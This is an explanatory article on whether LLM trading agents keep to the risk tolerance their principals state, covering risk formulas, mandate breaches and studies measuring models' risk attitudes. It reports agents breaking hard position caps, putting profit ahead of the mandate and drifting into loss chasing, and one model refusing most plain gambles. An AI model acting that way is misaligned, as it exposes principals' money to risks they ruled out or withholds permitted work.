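# Do AI agents respect the risk tolerance of the people whose money they handle?

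## What it means to honor a stated risk tolerance

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to write replies to text. An agent is such a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web search or a broker's ordering system, and run repeatedly toward a goal. Some agents now act on bank balances. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 language-model agents routinely held and moved real money in public markets. By then, the American retail broker Robinhood had also opened dedicated accounts to its customers' agents (Robinhood, 2026).

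The principal is the person or institution whose money the agent handles and whose instructions it should follow. Principals tell their agents how much risk they are willing to take. This stated risk tolerance may be a phrase ("I am cautious"), a point on a scale, or a set of numbers. Judging whether an agent has honored it takes care, because an agent can follow every number in its instructions and still take far more risk than the principal wanted, and because the final account balance is a poor guide to the risks the agent took.

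### From instruction to order

Most trading agents run in a loop. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides this loop into perceiving the market, remembering past experience, reasoning about what to do, and executing orders. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each started with $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. Every 15 to 45 minutes, software sent each model the current prices, its cash and open positions, and the results of its recent trades. The model could search the web and write notes to itself before issuing buy or sell orders, or none. The software checked the orders, passed them to the exchange, and updated the account before the next round. Over 57 days, each model made between 129 and 886 trades.

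The model receives the principal's instructions as text, alongside prices, news and its own notes. It also has to turn an intention into an order. Xia and colleagues treat confusing the two as a critical design failure, because a market cannot carry out a target such as "10% in this stock". The agent must work out how much of the stock the account already holds, how many shares to add, and what happens if the price moves or only part of the order goes through.

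### Preferences, limits and capacity

A risk mandate is the full set of risk instructions that an agent receives. It usually combines hard limits with general preferences. A hard limit is a numerical rule that each action or holding either follows or breaks, and one that breaks it is a breach. A general preference, such as "I am cautious" or "moderate growth", is too imprecise for any single purchase to contradict it. To test whether an agent follows such a preference, an observer must first translate it into something measurable.

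*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a mandate that separated a client's hard limit from softer wishes. Five models traded cryptocurrencies and American shares with simulated money. The client set a hard limit of 15% of the account in any one asset. The client also wanted the agent to keep between 5% and 15% in cash and to avoid selling an asset within an hour of buying it, but the agent could depart from these wishes if it gave a good reason.

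A mandate can contain conflicting instructions. In the two fleets of agents that Barton and colleagues studied, users set sliders for risk (from 1 to 5) and trading frequency, and also wrote a strategy in free text. When the trading-frequency slider and the text disagreed, agents in the first fleet followed the slider, while those in the second often followed the text. An evaluator who measured obedience against only one of these instructions would reach opposite verdicts on the two fleets.

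Willingness to take risk also differs from risk capacity, which is how much loss the principal can afford given income, age, savings and time horizon. Two people may call themselves moderate, though one has thirty years until retirement and the other needs the money for a tuition bill in June. Human advisers have a legal duty of suitability that covers both willingness and capacity. An agent with access to only a trading account and the word "moderate" has no information about capacity unless somebody provides it.

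### Measures of risk

Economists often describe willingness by a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). It comes from a formula for the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from wealth W:

U(W) = W^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log W when γ = 1

A higher γ means that extra wealth adds less and less satisfaction, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Economists speak of constant relative risk aversion because γ stays the same whether the person is rich or poor. In 1969 Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson worked out how such a person should divide money between a risky asset and a safe one. Elm Wealth's *Merton Share Derivations* (2024) gives the answer as

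share in the risky asset = μ / (γ × σ²)

where μ is the expected excess return (what the risky asset should earn above the safe one) and σ is volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly return. The square of volatility is the variance. The derivation in Johns Hopkins University's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* ends in a simple trade-off. An investor who puts a share k in the risky asset gains kμ in expected return and pays a penalty of ½γk²σ² for the risk. The gain rises in proportion to k and the penalty with its square, so there is a best point between them, where μ = γkσ².

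If stocks have an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20% (a variance of 0.04), an investor with γ = 2 should hold 0.05 / (2 × 0.04) = 62.5% of the account in stocks. An investor with γ = 5 should hold 25%. The volatility of the whole account is then 12.5% for the first investor and 5% for the second.

The investor keeps a constant fraction of the account at risk, so the dollar amount shrinks after a loss. If that fraction is 25%, the investor should hold $2,500 at risk in a $10,000 account, but only $2,000 if the account falls to $8,000. The fraction itself should fall to a quarter of its previous level when volatility doubles. The agents in Barton and colleagues' second fleet did not adjust this way. They traded with leverage, meaning positions larger than the money backing them, and their median leverage was 5 to 1 in both calm and volatile markets. They did change their leverage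 in response to the risk slider, but the same setting led to very different amounts of risk from one trade to the next.

Elm Wealth calls some of the formula's assumptions unrealistic, such as continuous rebalancing, but still recommends the formula as a rule of thumb. The formula also leaves out the investor's capacity for risk. The Johns Hopkins derivation assumes an investor with no wages and no other risks, though its notes add that a perfectly safe future income would count as extra wealth. If an investor with γ = 5 has $10,000 in the account and safe future income worth $30,000 today, the 25% stock allocation applies to the $40,000 total. That comes to $10,000, so the whole account would go into stocks.

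Loss aversion, by contrast, means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, however rich one is. The simplest version multiplies every loss by a number λ (lambda) and otherwise counts dollars at face value. A bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 is then worth ½ × 150 − ½ × λ × 100, which is positive only if λ is below 1.5, so a person with λ = 2 refuses it. A person with γ = 5 and $10,000 accepts it, because the bet gains $25 on average and the penalty for risk on so small a stake is about $4. An agent told to imitate a cautious person may therefore behave differently depending on which kind of caution it imitates, and a test with small bets may detect loss aversion but miss the other kind.

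Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far, as a percentage of that high point. Maximum drawdown is the largest such fall over a period, and it can differ a good deal from the loss on the original deposit. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a model from xAI increased its $10,000 to $11,554 but finished at about $8,000. It had lost 20% of the deposit, but its maximum drawdown was 30.9%.

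The Kelly stake, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly, is the bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run when the odds are known. For a contract that costs q dollars and pays $1 if an event happens, and a bettor who puts the probability of the event at p, the fraction of the bankroll to stake is

(p − q) / (1 − q)

For a contract priced at 50 cents with a true probability of 60%, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 20% of the bankroll. Few cautious people would bet that much. Kelly betting maximizes the logarithm of wealth, which corresponds to γ = 1. In the stock example above, γ = 1 means holding 125% of wealth in stocks, a fifth of them bought with borrowed money. Many practitioners stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one quarter in its betting agent because p is only an estimate. In the stock formula, taking a quarter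 of the Kelly share has the same effect as raising γ from 1 to 4.

### A $10,000 account

Suppose a principal puts $10,000 in an account and writes to the agent: "I am a moderate investor. Hold at most 10% of the account in any one stock. Stop buying if the account falls 10% from its peak." The last two sentences are hard limits. At the start, the agent can hold at most $1,000 of any one stock and must stop buying if the account falls to $9,000. If the account first climbs to $12,000, the agent must stop buying if it then falls to $10,800, even though the principal is still in profit.

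"Moderate" has to be converted into numbers before anyone can check whether an agent respected it. With γ = 3 and the figures used above, it means holding about 42% of the account in a broad mix of stocks, for an account volatility of about 8%. Another reader might choose γ = 2 or γ = 4, and nobody can say that the principal meant 3, but the choice makes little difference in the cases below.

One agent puts $2,500 into a single stock. That is 25% of the account and a plain breach, whatever the stock does next.

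Another agent puts $950 into each of ten stocks. Each holding is 9.5% of the account, so the agent has kept to the limit. But all ten companies make computer chips, and their shares rise and fall together. Stanford University's *Portfolios of Two Assets* shows that when two assets move in perfect step, the risk of the combination is the weighted sum of their separate risks. The same is true of ten assets, so spreading money across them does not reduce the risk. Suppose each stock has a volatility of 40%. If the ten moved independently, the account's volatility would be about 12%. With a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, it is about 36%, which is more than four times what γ = 3 allows and beyond any ordinary sense of "moderate". A 20% slump in chip stocks would take $1,900 off the account. If it happened overnight, the account would open at $8,100, and the stop at $9,000 would trigger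 too late to prevent the loss.

A third agent begins well, with $400 in each of ten unrelated stocks, or 40% of the account. The stocks fall by a fifth and the account drops to $9,200, a loss of 8%. Over the following rounds, the agent buys more until it holds $800 of each stock. No holding exceeds 10%, and the account has not reached the stop. But 87% of the remaining money is now in stocks, and a further 2.5% fall in them would bring the account to $9,000. An investor with constant γ would have gone back to 40%, or $368 per stock. Raising the share of the remaining money at risk after a loss is loss chasing. It is also drift here, because the agent gradually moved away from a mandate that had not changed.

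### Guidance and enforcement

The principal in this example has given prompt-level guidance, meaning that the limits exist only as text the model reads, and nothing stops the agent from breaking them. The alternative is an enforced limit, which software outside the model applies to every order regardless of what the model decides. Software enforcing a 10% cap would have rejected the first agent's purchase.

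The same cap can give quite different evidence about a model depending on whether software enforces it. Zhang and colleagues capped each market at 15% of the account and enforced the cap in software, while their advice on how to size a bet appeared only in the prompt. A model that stayed under 15% may have been prudent, or the software may have blocked it, and we can't tell which from the holdings alone. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, orders could exceed the client's 15% cap. A program recorded the many breaches, so we can learn about the models themselves from those records.

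Software can enforce a risk limit only if someone has written it as a rule. A check on single stocks would allow a portfolio of ten chip makers. Wang and colleagues address a version of this problem with software that applies five limits, one of which caps the total money on contracts that depend on the same event. The others cap each trade and the total exposure, sell a position after a set loss, and freeze new purchases after a set drawdown. A cap per industry would serve a similar purpose for stocks, but only if the designer thought to include it, and it could still miss ten companies that share a major customer. Xia and colleagues report that studies of trading agents often mention such safeguards but seldom describe them in enough detail to reproduce.

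### Four causes of failure

When nothing blocks a bad order, a reader cannot tell from the order alone why the agent placed it. The 25% holding could have had several causes.

The agent may have misread the instruction. If it took "at most 10%" as a cap on each order, it could buy 10%, then 10%, then 5%, and every order would fit the cap as it read it. People can also reasonably disagree about how to measure a position. Zhang and colleagues apply their cap to what the agent paid, not to what the position is now worth. By that rule, a $950 purchase that grows to $1,400 is still within the cap. Measured at market value, it is more than 13% of the account and breaches the cap. If the principal doesn't specify the measure, the instruction allows either one.

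The agent may also have understood the limit but miscalculated. Zhao and colleagues trace many breaches of their 15% cap to miscalculations. The models combined existing holdings, new orders and price changes incorrectly, and some treated 15% as a target to fill, leaving no margin for a price rise. GPT-5.4 broke the cap about 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max about 36. Bad data can also cause a breach even when the model makes no error. In one run, which the researchers discarded, the account display lagged behind the trades, so the agent saw no new position and placed the same order several times.

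A third cause is a competing goal, most often profit. If an agent is 90% sure of an event priced at 60 cents, the Kelly stake is 75% of the bankroll. An agent that bets 75% despite a 15% cap has read and calculated correctly but put growth ahead of the mandate. Sometimes the goal comes from the instructions. Zhao and colleagues' prompt ends with "Profit is your primary mission" and allows moderate departures from the client's softer wishes when the profit signal is strong. An agent that neglected those wishes was roughly following its instructions, but the same prompt prohibited breaking the hard limits.

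The last cause is drift, in which the agent follows the mandate in early rounds but departs from it later, as its notes, losses and past decisions accumulate in the text it reads. Drift overlaps with the other causes, because an agent that doubles its stakes after a loss may be pursuing its own goal of recovering the loss. It differs from them in that it can't be detected from a single decision at the start.

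Experimenters can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They can ask the agent to restate the limit in its own words, give it the correct figure for its holdings after the trade, or delete the sentence about profit. To test for drift, they can give the same account and mandate to a copy of the model with no history and compare its orders with the original agent's. The agent's written reasoning is of limited help. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a pass rate of 0.877 on Zhao and colleagues' hard rules, but many of its compliant decisions included little explicit checking of the rules, and some relied on an incorrect understanding of the account.

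### Profit and loss as evidence

A loss alone doesn't prove that an agent disobeyed its mandate. The investor with γ = 5, who holds only 25% in stocks, expects to earn 1.25% a year more than cash, with a volatility of 5%. If returns follow a bell curve, that investor does worse than cash in about two years out of five. The bolder investor with γ = 2 does worse than cash just as often, because the expected gain and volatility are both two and a half times as large. Even an agent that carried out either mandate perfectly would often disappoint its principal, and a principal who dismissed it after a bad year would mostly be punishing it for bad luck.

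Profit is no better as a test. If the single stock in the first agent's portfolio rises by 40%, the account gains $1,000, but throughout that time the principal has carried a risk that the mandate ruled out. The agent breached the mandate when it bought the stock. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return over the month, 5.77% and 5.74%, but their pass rates on the hard rules were 0.877 and 0.682. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate of the five models, 0.888, but its 3.5% return was the lowest of these three.

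The size of a loss can still be a reason to look closer. If returns followed a bell curve, a moderate account with a volatility of 8% should lose 19% in a year less than once in a century. Such a loss is somewhat more likely in real markets, where extreme falls are more common than a bell curve implies. A principal who sees one should check what the agent held, and when, against the mandate, since it could be explained by, for example, ten chip makers at 9.5% of the account each.

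## Lottery choices and investor questionnaires

An agent that holds a cautious portfolio after being told to be cautious may have followed the instruction, or it may have bought what it would have bought anyway. To tell which, researchers need to know the model's default risk attitude, meaning how much risk it accepts when nobody has told it what to prefer. They usually measure this with one-off questions taken from economics and financial planning. They then tell the model to take more or less risk, ask the same questions again and compare the answers. The default and the size of the shift are separate findings, since a model that is cautious by default may still be easy to steer.

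### Paired choices and fitted formulas

In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a test in which people choose between a safer and a riskier option in each row of a list. The terms change from row to row, and the row at which a person switches from one option to the other shows how much risk that person will accept. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for nine language models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. Each row offers a choice between a sure payment and the same gamble, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure payment rises from 5 tokens to 15 over eleven rows.

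In the row with a sure payment of 8 tokens, the gamble is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 tokens on average. A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average, would take it. A chooser who takes the 8 tokens instead gives up 2 tokens of expected gain for certainty. If the tokens were that chooser's entire wealth, the choice would imply a γ of at least 0.24 in the utility formula given earlier.

The certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. A chooser who prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens, but takes a sure 10 over the gamble, has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. On this list that counts as risk-neutral, and anything lower counts as risk-averse.

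Small stakes limit how well the list can measure risk aversion. If each token were worth a dollar, even the previous section's investor with γ = 5 and $10,000 would make the same choices as a risk-neutral person. A certainty equivalent of 9.5 is therefore consistent with both someone who is indifferent to risk and someone who is very careful with savings.

Researchers can also collect hundreds of choices and look for the formula that best reproduces them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between pairs of portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ. They fitted the score

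V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

so that a higher β means a heavier penalty for risk. With returns in percent, a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% has R = 125. One that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20% has R = 544. The second portfolio gets the higher score unless β is above 7/419, or about 0.017.

### Measuring loss aversion

Loss aversion needs its own test because it can be measured only with bets that combine a possible gain with a possible loss. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models equal chances of gaining an amount G or losing an amount L, and found the boundary at which a model accepts half the time. The ratio of G to L along that boundary is λ, the measure of loss aversion. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) explains that bets with only losses reveal just the product of λ and a measure of the model's consistency, so they can't distinguish a model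 that dislikes losses more from one that chooses more consistently.

Researchers disagree about the human benchmark. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites three reviews of experiments on people. One found an average λ of 1.96 across 150 studies, and another found 1.31 across 17. The third reanalyzed the data behind the first and found 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size.

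Recent models are mostly near the low end of that range. The Qwen3 reasoning models in *Sparks of Rationality* had a λ of about 1, meaning they weighed losses and gains about equally. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) fitted prospect theory, which holds that people judge gains and losses from a reference point and misjudge probabilities, to models' choices. The theory fitted larger models better, but λ was above 1 for some models and below 1 for others. A principal who is averse to losses therefore can't assume that a model will give losses extra weight by default.

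### Questionnaires for investors

Financial planners more often use questionnaires, which add up points across several answers. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) used the 13-item scale that John Grable and Ruth Lytton published in 1999. One item offers a game-show contestant $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. These answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and their average payoffs are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. A contestant who picks the answer with the highest average payoff therefore gets the top score for risk-taking.

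*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) uses a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab. Two of its seven questions concern the investor's time horizon. The other five produce a risk score from the investor's knowledge, willingness to take risks, past holdings, reaction to a loss and preferred range of outcomes. A model has no past holdings, so it can only answer as an invented investor.

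### Default attitudes

On small, bare gambles, most leading models of 2026 behave as if they were risk-neutral. In tests by Mikaelson and colleagues where models chose tokens for themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 all had certainty equivalents of 9.50. Claude Opus 5 was slightly cautious at 9.10, and Llama 4 Maverick was slightly risk-seeking at 10.44. OpenAI's full-size models moved closer to risk neutrality over successive generations, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

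Better arithmetic doesn't explain the trend, because most of the older models also calculated the expected value correctly. They more often chose against it because of details in the story. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that contained no reasoning about the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This matters when a model handles a client's money, because it receives the client's circumstances as the same kind of detail.

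The models became less risk-neutral as the sums grew. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. To get a certain payment instead of the gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing at $10 and about 8% of the average at $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. A person with their whole wealth at stake would give up 13% with γ = 1, 25% with γ = 2 and 33% with γ = 3. Even at the highest stakes, all four models were less risk-averse than the "moderate" investor with γ = 3 in the previous section.

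An investment setting also made models more cautious. One scenario put the model in charge of a pension fund for schoolteachers and offered a choice between a certain annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to risk-neutral in nearly every other scenario, gave up more than 20% of the expected value here. Claude Opus 5 explained one of its cautious choices by citing the fund's obligations to retirees who could not absorb a shortfall. That explanation concerns risk capacity, though it may not reflect what drove the choice.

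Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Multiplying β by 200 gives a rough equivalent of γ, so the range is about 0.6 to 2.3. With the stock figures used earlier (a 5% excess return and 20% volatility), the most cautious model would put about 55% of an account in stocks, and the least cautious would borrow to hold stocks worth about twice the account's value. A model counts as risk-averse here if it needs any extra return to choose a riskier option.

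Two differences in method may explain why these models looked more risk-averse than those in the token test. Buchanan and Foster asked about portfolios, and they required the models to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Mikaelson and colleagues found that early GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning. An agent that reasons before trading may therefore have a different default risk tolerance from the same model answering immediately.

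### Assigned risk levels and investor profiles

The questionnaire study by Cho and colleagues is recent, but it tested models from 2024, so its scores are out of date. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B the Schwab questionnaire 100 times each, first with the words "Suppose you are an individual investor" and then with a more specific profile. The table shows the average risk scores, where a higher score means a higher tolerance for risk.

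| Profile in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.73 | 17.90 | 21.83 |
| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |
| In their 20s | 29.86 | 24.09 | 23.33 |
| In their 50s | 19.87 | 21.05 | 15.20 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.18 | 8.05 | 7.13 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.56 | 31.00 | 30.81 |
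| No investing experience | 9.64 | 9.00 | 5.15 |
| Professional experience | 26.78 | 26.04 | 24.09 |

By default, GPT-4o came out as a moderately aggressive investor and the other two as moderate investors. Gemini's answers stayed the same in all 100 runs, while GPT-4o's varied the most. A client who made the same request to GPT-4o twice could therefore have received answers that reflected different attitudes to risk.

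All three models shifted substantially toward the risk level named in the prompt, but their time horizons changed in different ways. GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investor a longer time horizon than the risk-averse one (average scores of 17.78 and 12.31), whereas Gemini gave the risk-seeking investor a much shorter one (10 against 18). Llama's time horizon barely changed.

Personal facts affected the models' answers almost as strongly as direct instructions. For all three models, "no investing experience" produced a lower risk score than "risk-averse". Part of this is mechanical, because two of the five risk questions ask about knowledge and past holdings. But wealth and experience also changed the answers to the question about willingness to take risks. The models treated people with less money as wanting less risk. That is often a sensible guess, but it conflates the capacity to take risks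 with the willingness to take them, and a poor client who has asked for a high-risk portfolio might not get one.

### Base models, instruction tuning and preference training

Wang, Li and Chen studied how a model's training affects its default behavior and its response to instructions. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of requests and good replies. Many also use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

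The study tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Nearly all date from 2024, so these scores are also out of date. Each model answered the Grable-Lytton scale under direct, aggressive and cautious prompts, with five phrasings of each. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of lottery choices. It gives the share of a model's choices that the best-fitting utility formula predicted correctly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

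| Model | Direct | Aggressive | Cautious | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.84 | 33.32 | 24.96 | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.92 | 31.40 | 21.48 | 60.1% |

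Under the direct prompt, all six scores fell in the scale's "average" band. The models differed far more in how they responded to instructions. The gap between the aggressive and cautious scores was about 10 points for the base Llama and 27 for its instruction-tuned version. The mathematics model moved by only 8 points and stayed in the average band even under the cautious prompt. Two models in the same band by default can therefore differ greatly in how much control they give a principal.

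Models with similar questionnaire scores can still make choices in different ways. Wang, Li and Chen tried a wide range of utility formulas, including constant relative risk aversion and prospect theory. One predicted nearly 94% of Llama Instruct's choices, but none did much better than chance for the DeepSeek model. Quoting a γ or a λ for such a model would be misleading, because the number describes a rule the model doesn't follow.

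The paper reports poor fits for base and "RLHF-aligned" models, but its evidence on preference training is weak. The two poorly fitted models that had received further training specialize in mathematics and reasoning, and Meta also used preference training to make Llama Instruct, the best-fitted model of all. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that instruction-tuned models choose more consistently and respond more strongly to risk instructions than their base versions.

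The researchers next tried to give the models an exact risk attitude, defined by a formula. They used the formula to generate sample choices and put up to 40 of these in the prompt as examples to imitate. The models' agreement with the formula on new lotteries did not improve, however many examples they saw. A description such as "cautious" had moved the same models' questionnaire scores considerably. Small models of that generation could evidently act on a described risk attitude but not infer one from a record of somebody's choices.

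Further training worked much better. The researchers used six target formulas, including log utility, a strongly risk-seeking formula and prospect theory with λ = 2.25. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the target's choices, the six models agreed with their targets on 58% to 97% of new lotteries. Direct preference optimization, which also shows the model the rejected option, produced 85% to 98% agreement and beat supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. The target formulas themselves predicted 94% to almost 100% of the choices, because the researchers had deliberately added some randomness to the choices.

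The trained attitude carried over to lotteries with four options, where agreement was between 71% and 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a questionnaire covering five domains, training changed answers about financial risks most, and answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life much less. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to a chosen β with high precision. A later section discusses training as a way to make agents comply with a mandate.

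### When "risk-averse" changes nothing

When a model is cautious by default, it can follow an instruction to be cautious and still appear to ignore it, because its behavior barely changes. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the seller in 60 rounds of an auction. In each round the seller sets a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which the item will not sell. If the item sells, the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. A high reserve can raise the price, but it also increases the chance that the item goes unsold and the seller earns nothing.

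Without any instruction about risk, the models set average reserve prices of 16 to 23, while people in the same experiment averaged 27. GPT-4o sold the item in roughly nine rounds out of ten. The models raised their reserves when told to be risk-seeking but barely changed them when told to be risk-averse, since they already preferred a safe sale.

Feng and colleagues also gave the models a task in which a vendor decides how many newspapers to order before knowing the demand. Without instructions, the models ordered close to the quantity that maximizes expected profit. The "risk-averse" instruction lowered their orders and the "risk-seeking" instruction raised them, whereas in the auction the "risk-averse" instruction had shown no effect. An evaluator who saw only the risk-averse condition of the auction could not tell whether the models had followed the instruction or would have acted the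 same way without it.

Telling an agent to be "loss-averse" may lead it to take risks its principal doesn't want. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gives simulated stock traders a prompt in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, measured against reference points such as the purchase price. The study associates this loss aversion with selling winners too early, reluctance to cut losses, and keeping to a trading style after a drawdown. An agent that followed such a prompt might keep a falling stock to avoid making the loss final, even if its principal only wanted less risk.

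### Alignment training and caution

Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and this training may also change the models' attitude to money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, first tested 50 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, with five kinds of risk question. The models differed widely. When asked to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, they gave average answers ranging from 0 to 8.11. Models that ranked as safer on an outside leaderboard tended to be more risk-averse, but the link explained only about 9% of the variation between rankings.

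The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an early model with few ethical guardrails, on fewer than 200 question-and-answer pairs that illustrate harmless, helpful and honest behavior. In one test, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it on an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average. The original model bet $5.65 and the retrained one bet $1.05. With $100 to invest, the original model put in $58.75 and the retrained one put in nothing. In a choice between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds, the score for the stock allocation fell from 5.84 to 3.49 out of 10 after retraining.

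When told to be risk-loving, the retrained model still bet none of its $10, while the original bet $8.16. However, a version trained only on the harmlessness examples bet $9.00 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse. Alignment training can therefore keep a model cautious even when it is told to take risks, but it doesn't always do so.

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and models from the Llama and Qwen families. Across the five models, a 10% rise in ethics scores was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. It is less clear that ethics itself caused the change. In the Mistral model, a measure of sentiment also fell from 70% to 17%, and some of the training examples teach a model to decline requests, which could easily lead it to bet zero.

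The default attitudes of 2026 models are also evidence against a simple rule that more alignment means more caution. Their developers train them far more extensively than anyone trained Mistral-7B, yet most are close to risk-neutral on small gambles. Anthropic's models are a partial exception. Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious frontier model in Mikaelson and colleagues' overall profile. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer 69% of the plain token gambles on behalf of a person, while Opus 5 refused none. The refusals seemed to depend on wording, since in one scenario they fell from 89% to 1% when the sure option came first.

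### What models say and what they choose

A principal might try to avoid this testing by asking the agent how much risk it intends to take. Economists call such an answer a stated preference, and they call a person's actual choices revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the same distinction to the general principles a model states and the decisions it makes in concrete situations.

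Ouyang and colleagues found some agreement between models' stated risk preferences and their choices. They asked each of their 50 models 100 times whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Models that answered "risk-loving" more often bet more in the $10 test. Those that answered "risk-averse" more often chose safer options in two other tests, including the one with stocks and bonds. In each test, however, only one of these two groups differed clearly from the risk-neutral models.

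Such a result shows that self-descriptions help to rank a very mixed group of models, but not that any one model can accurately describe its own habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined that question for behavior in general, with risk as only one possible application. A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. Each model's answers fitted its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fitted the behavior of others. The study concludes that models have a theory of how AI systems behave, but not of how they themselves behave. An agent's claim to be a careful investor therefore mostly reflects what AI systems tend to say.

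### Imaginary money and familiar questions

These tests don't pay out real winnings. Holt and Laury found that people became more risk-averse as real payoffs grew, an effect that hypothetical questions can miss. It is unclear what a real payoff would be for a model. Mikaelson and colleagues told their models that each token was worth $10 to a person, and Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious by 0.67 tokens. Since no money was paid, the sentence about money must have caused the shift.

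Irrelevant changes in presentation can also alter the result. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 put nearly all their weight on one label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. The researchers corrected for position by asking every question in both orders, but there is no such correction when an agent reads a list of funds. In the token test, rewording barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 shifted by about one token when the options changed places. It shifted by 1.5 tokens, more than the distance between its default and neutrality, when all the rows appeared together instead of separately.

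The questions are also familiar, because economists have published lottery experiments for decades and models were very likely trained on many of them. A model that recognizes a textbook problem may compute the expected value because such problems usually require it. Every gamble in Mikaelson and colleagues' study had even odds, and the prompt stated them. Trading agents have to estimate the odds in a market, and one that overestimates its chances can take too much risk even if its attitude to risk is suitably cautious.

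Most importantly, these tests have no principal, meaning a real person whose money the model manages. A model told "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual" is playing a cautious person, not looking after that person's savings. In the closest test, models estimated what a human would prefer and then chose tokens on that human's behalf. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B made no meaningful adjustment. But the human was imaginary and had stated no risk tolerance, so even the models that adjusted were following their own guess about what people want. Each question also stood alone, with no earlier loss to recover and no hard limit to break.

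## One-time portfolio recommendations

People who ask a chatbot how to invest their savings usually tell it more than their risk tolerance. They may mention their age, salary and debts, and when they will need the money. Researchers imitate this by describing a client, asking a model for a portfolio, and then changing the client's stated risk tolerance to see whether the portfolio changes. These studies show how a model turns a phrase such as "moderately aggressive" into portfolio percentages, and what it does with the client's other circumstances. They can't show whether the model would keep to the client's risk tolerance once prices moved, because the exchange ends with the recommendation.

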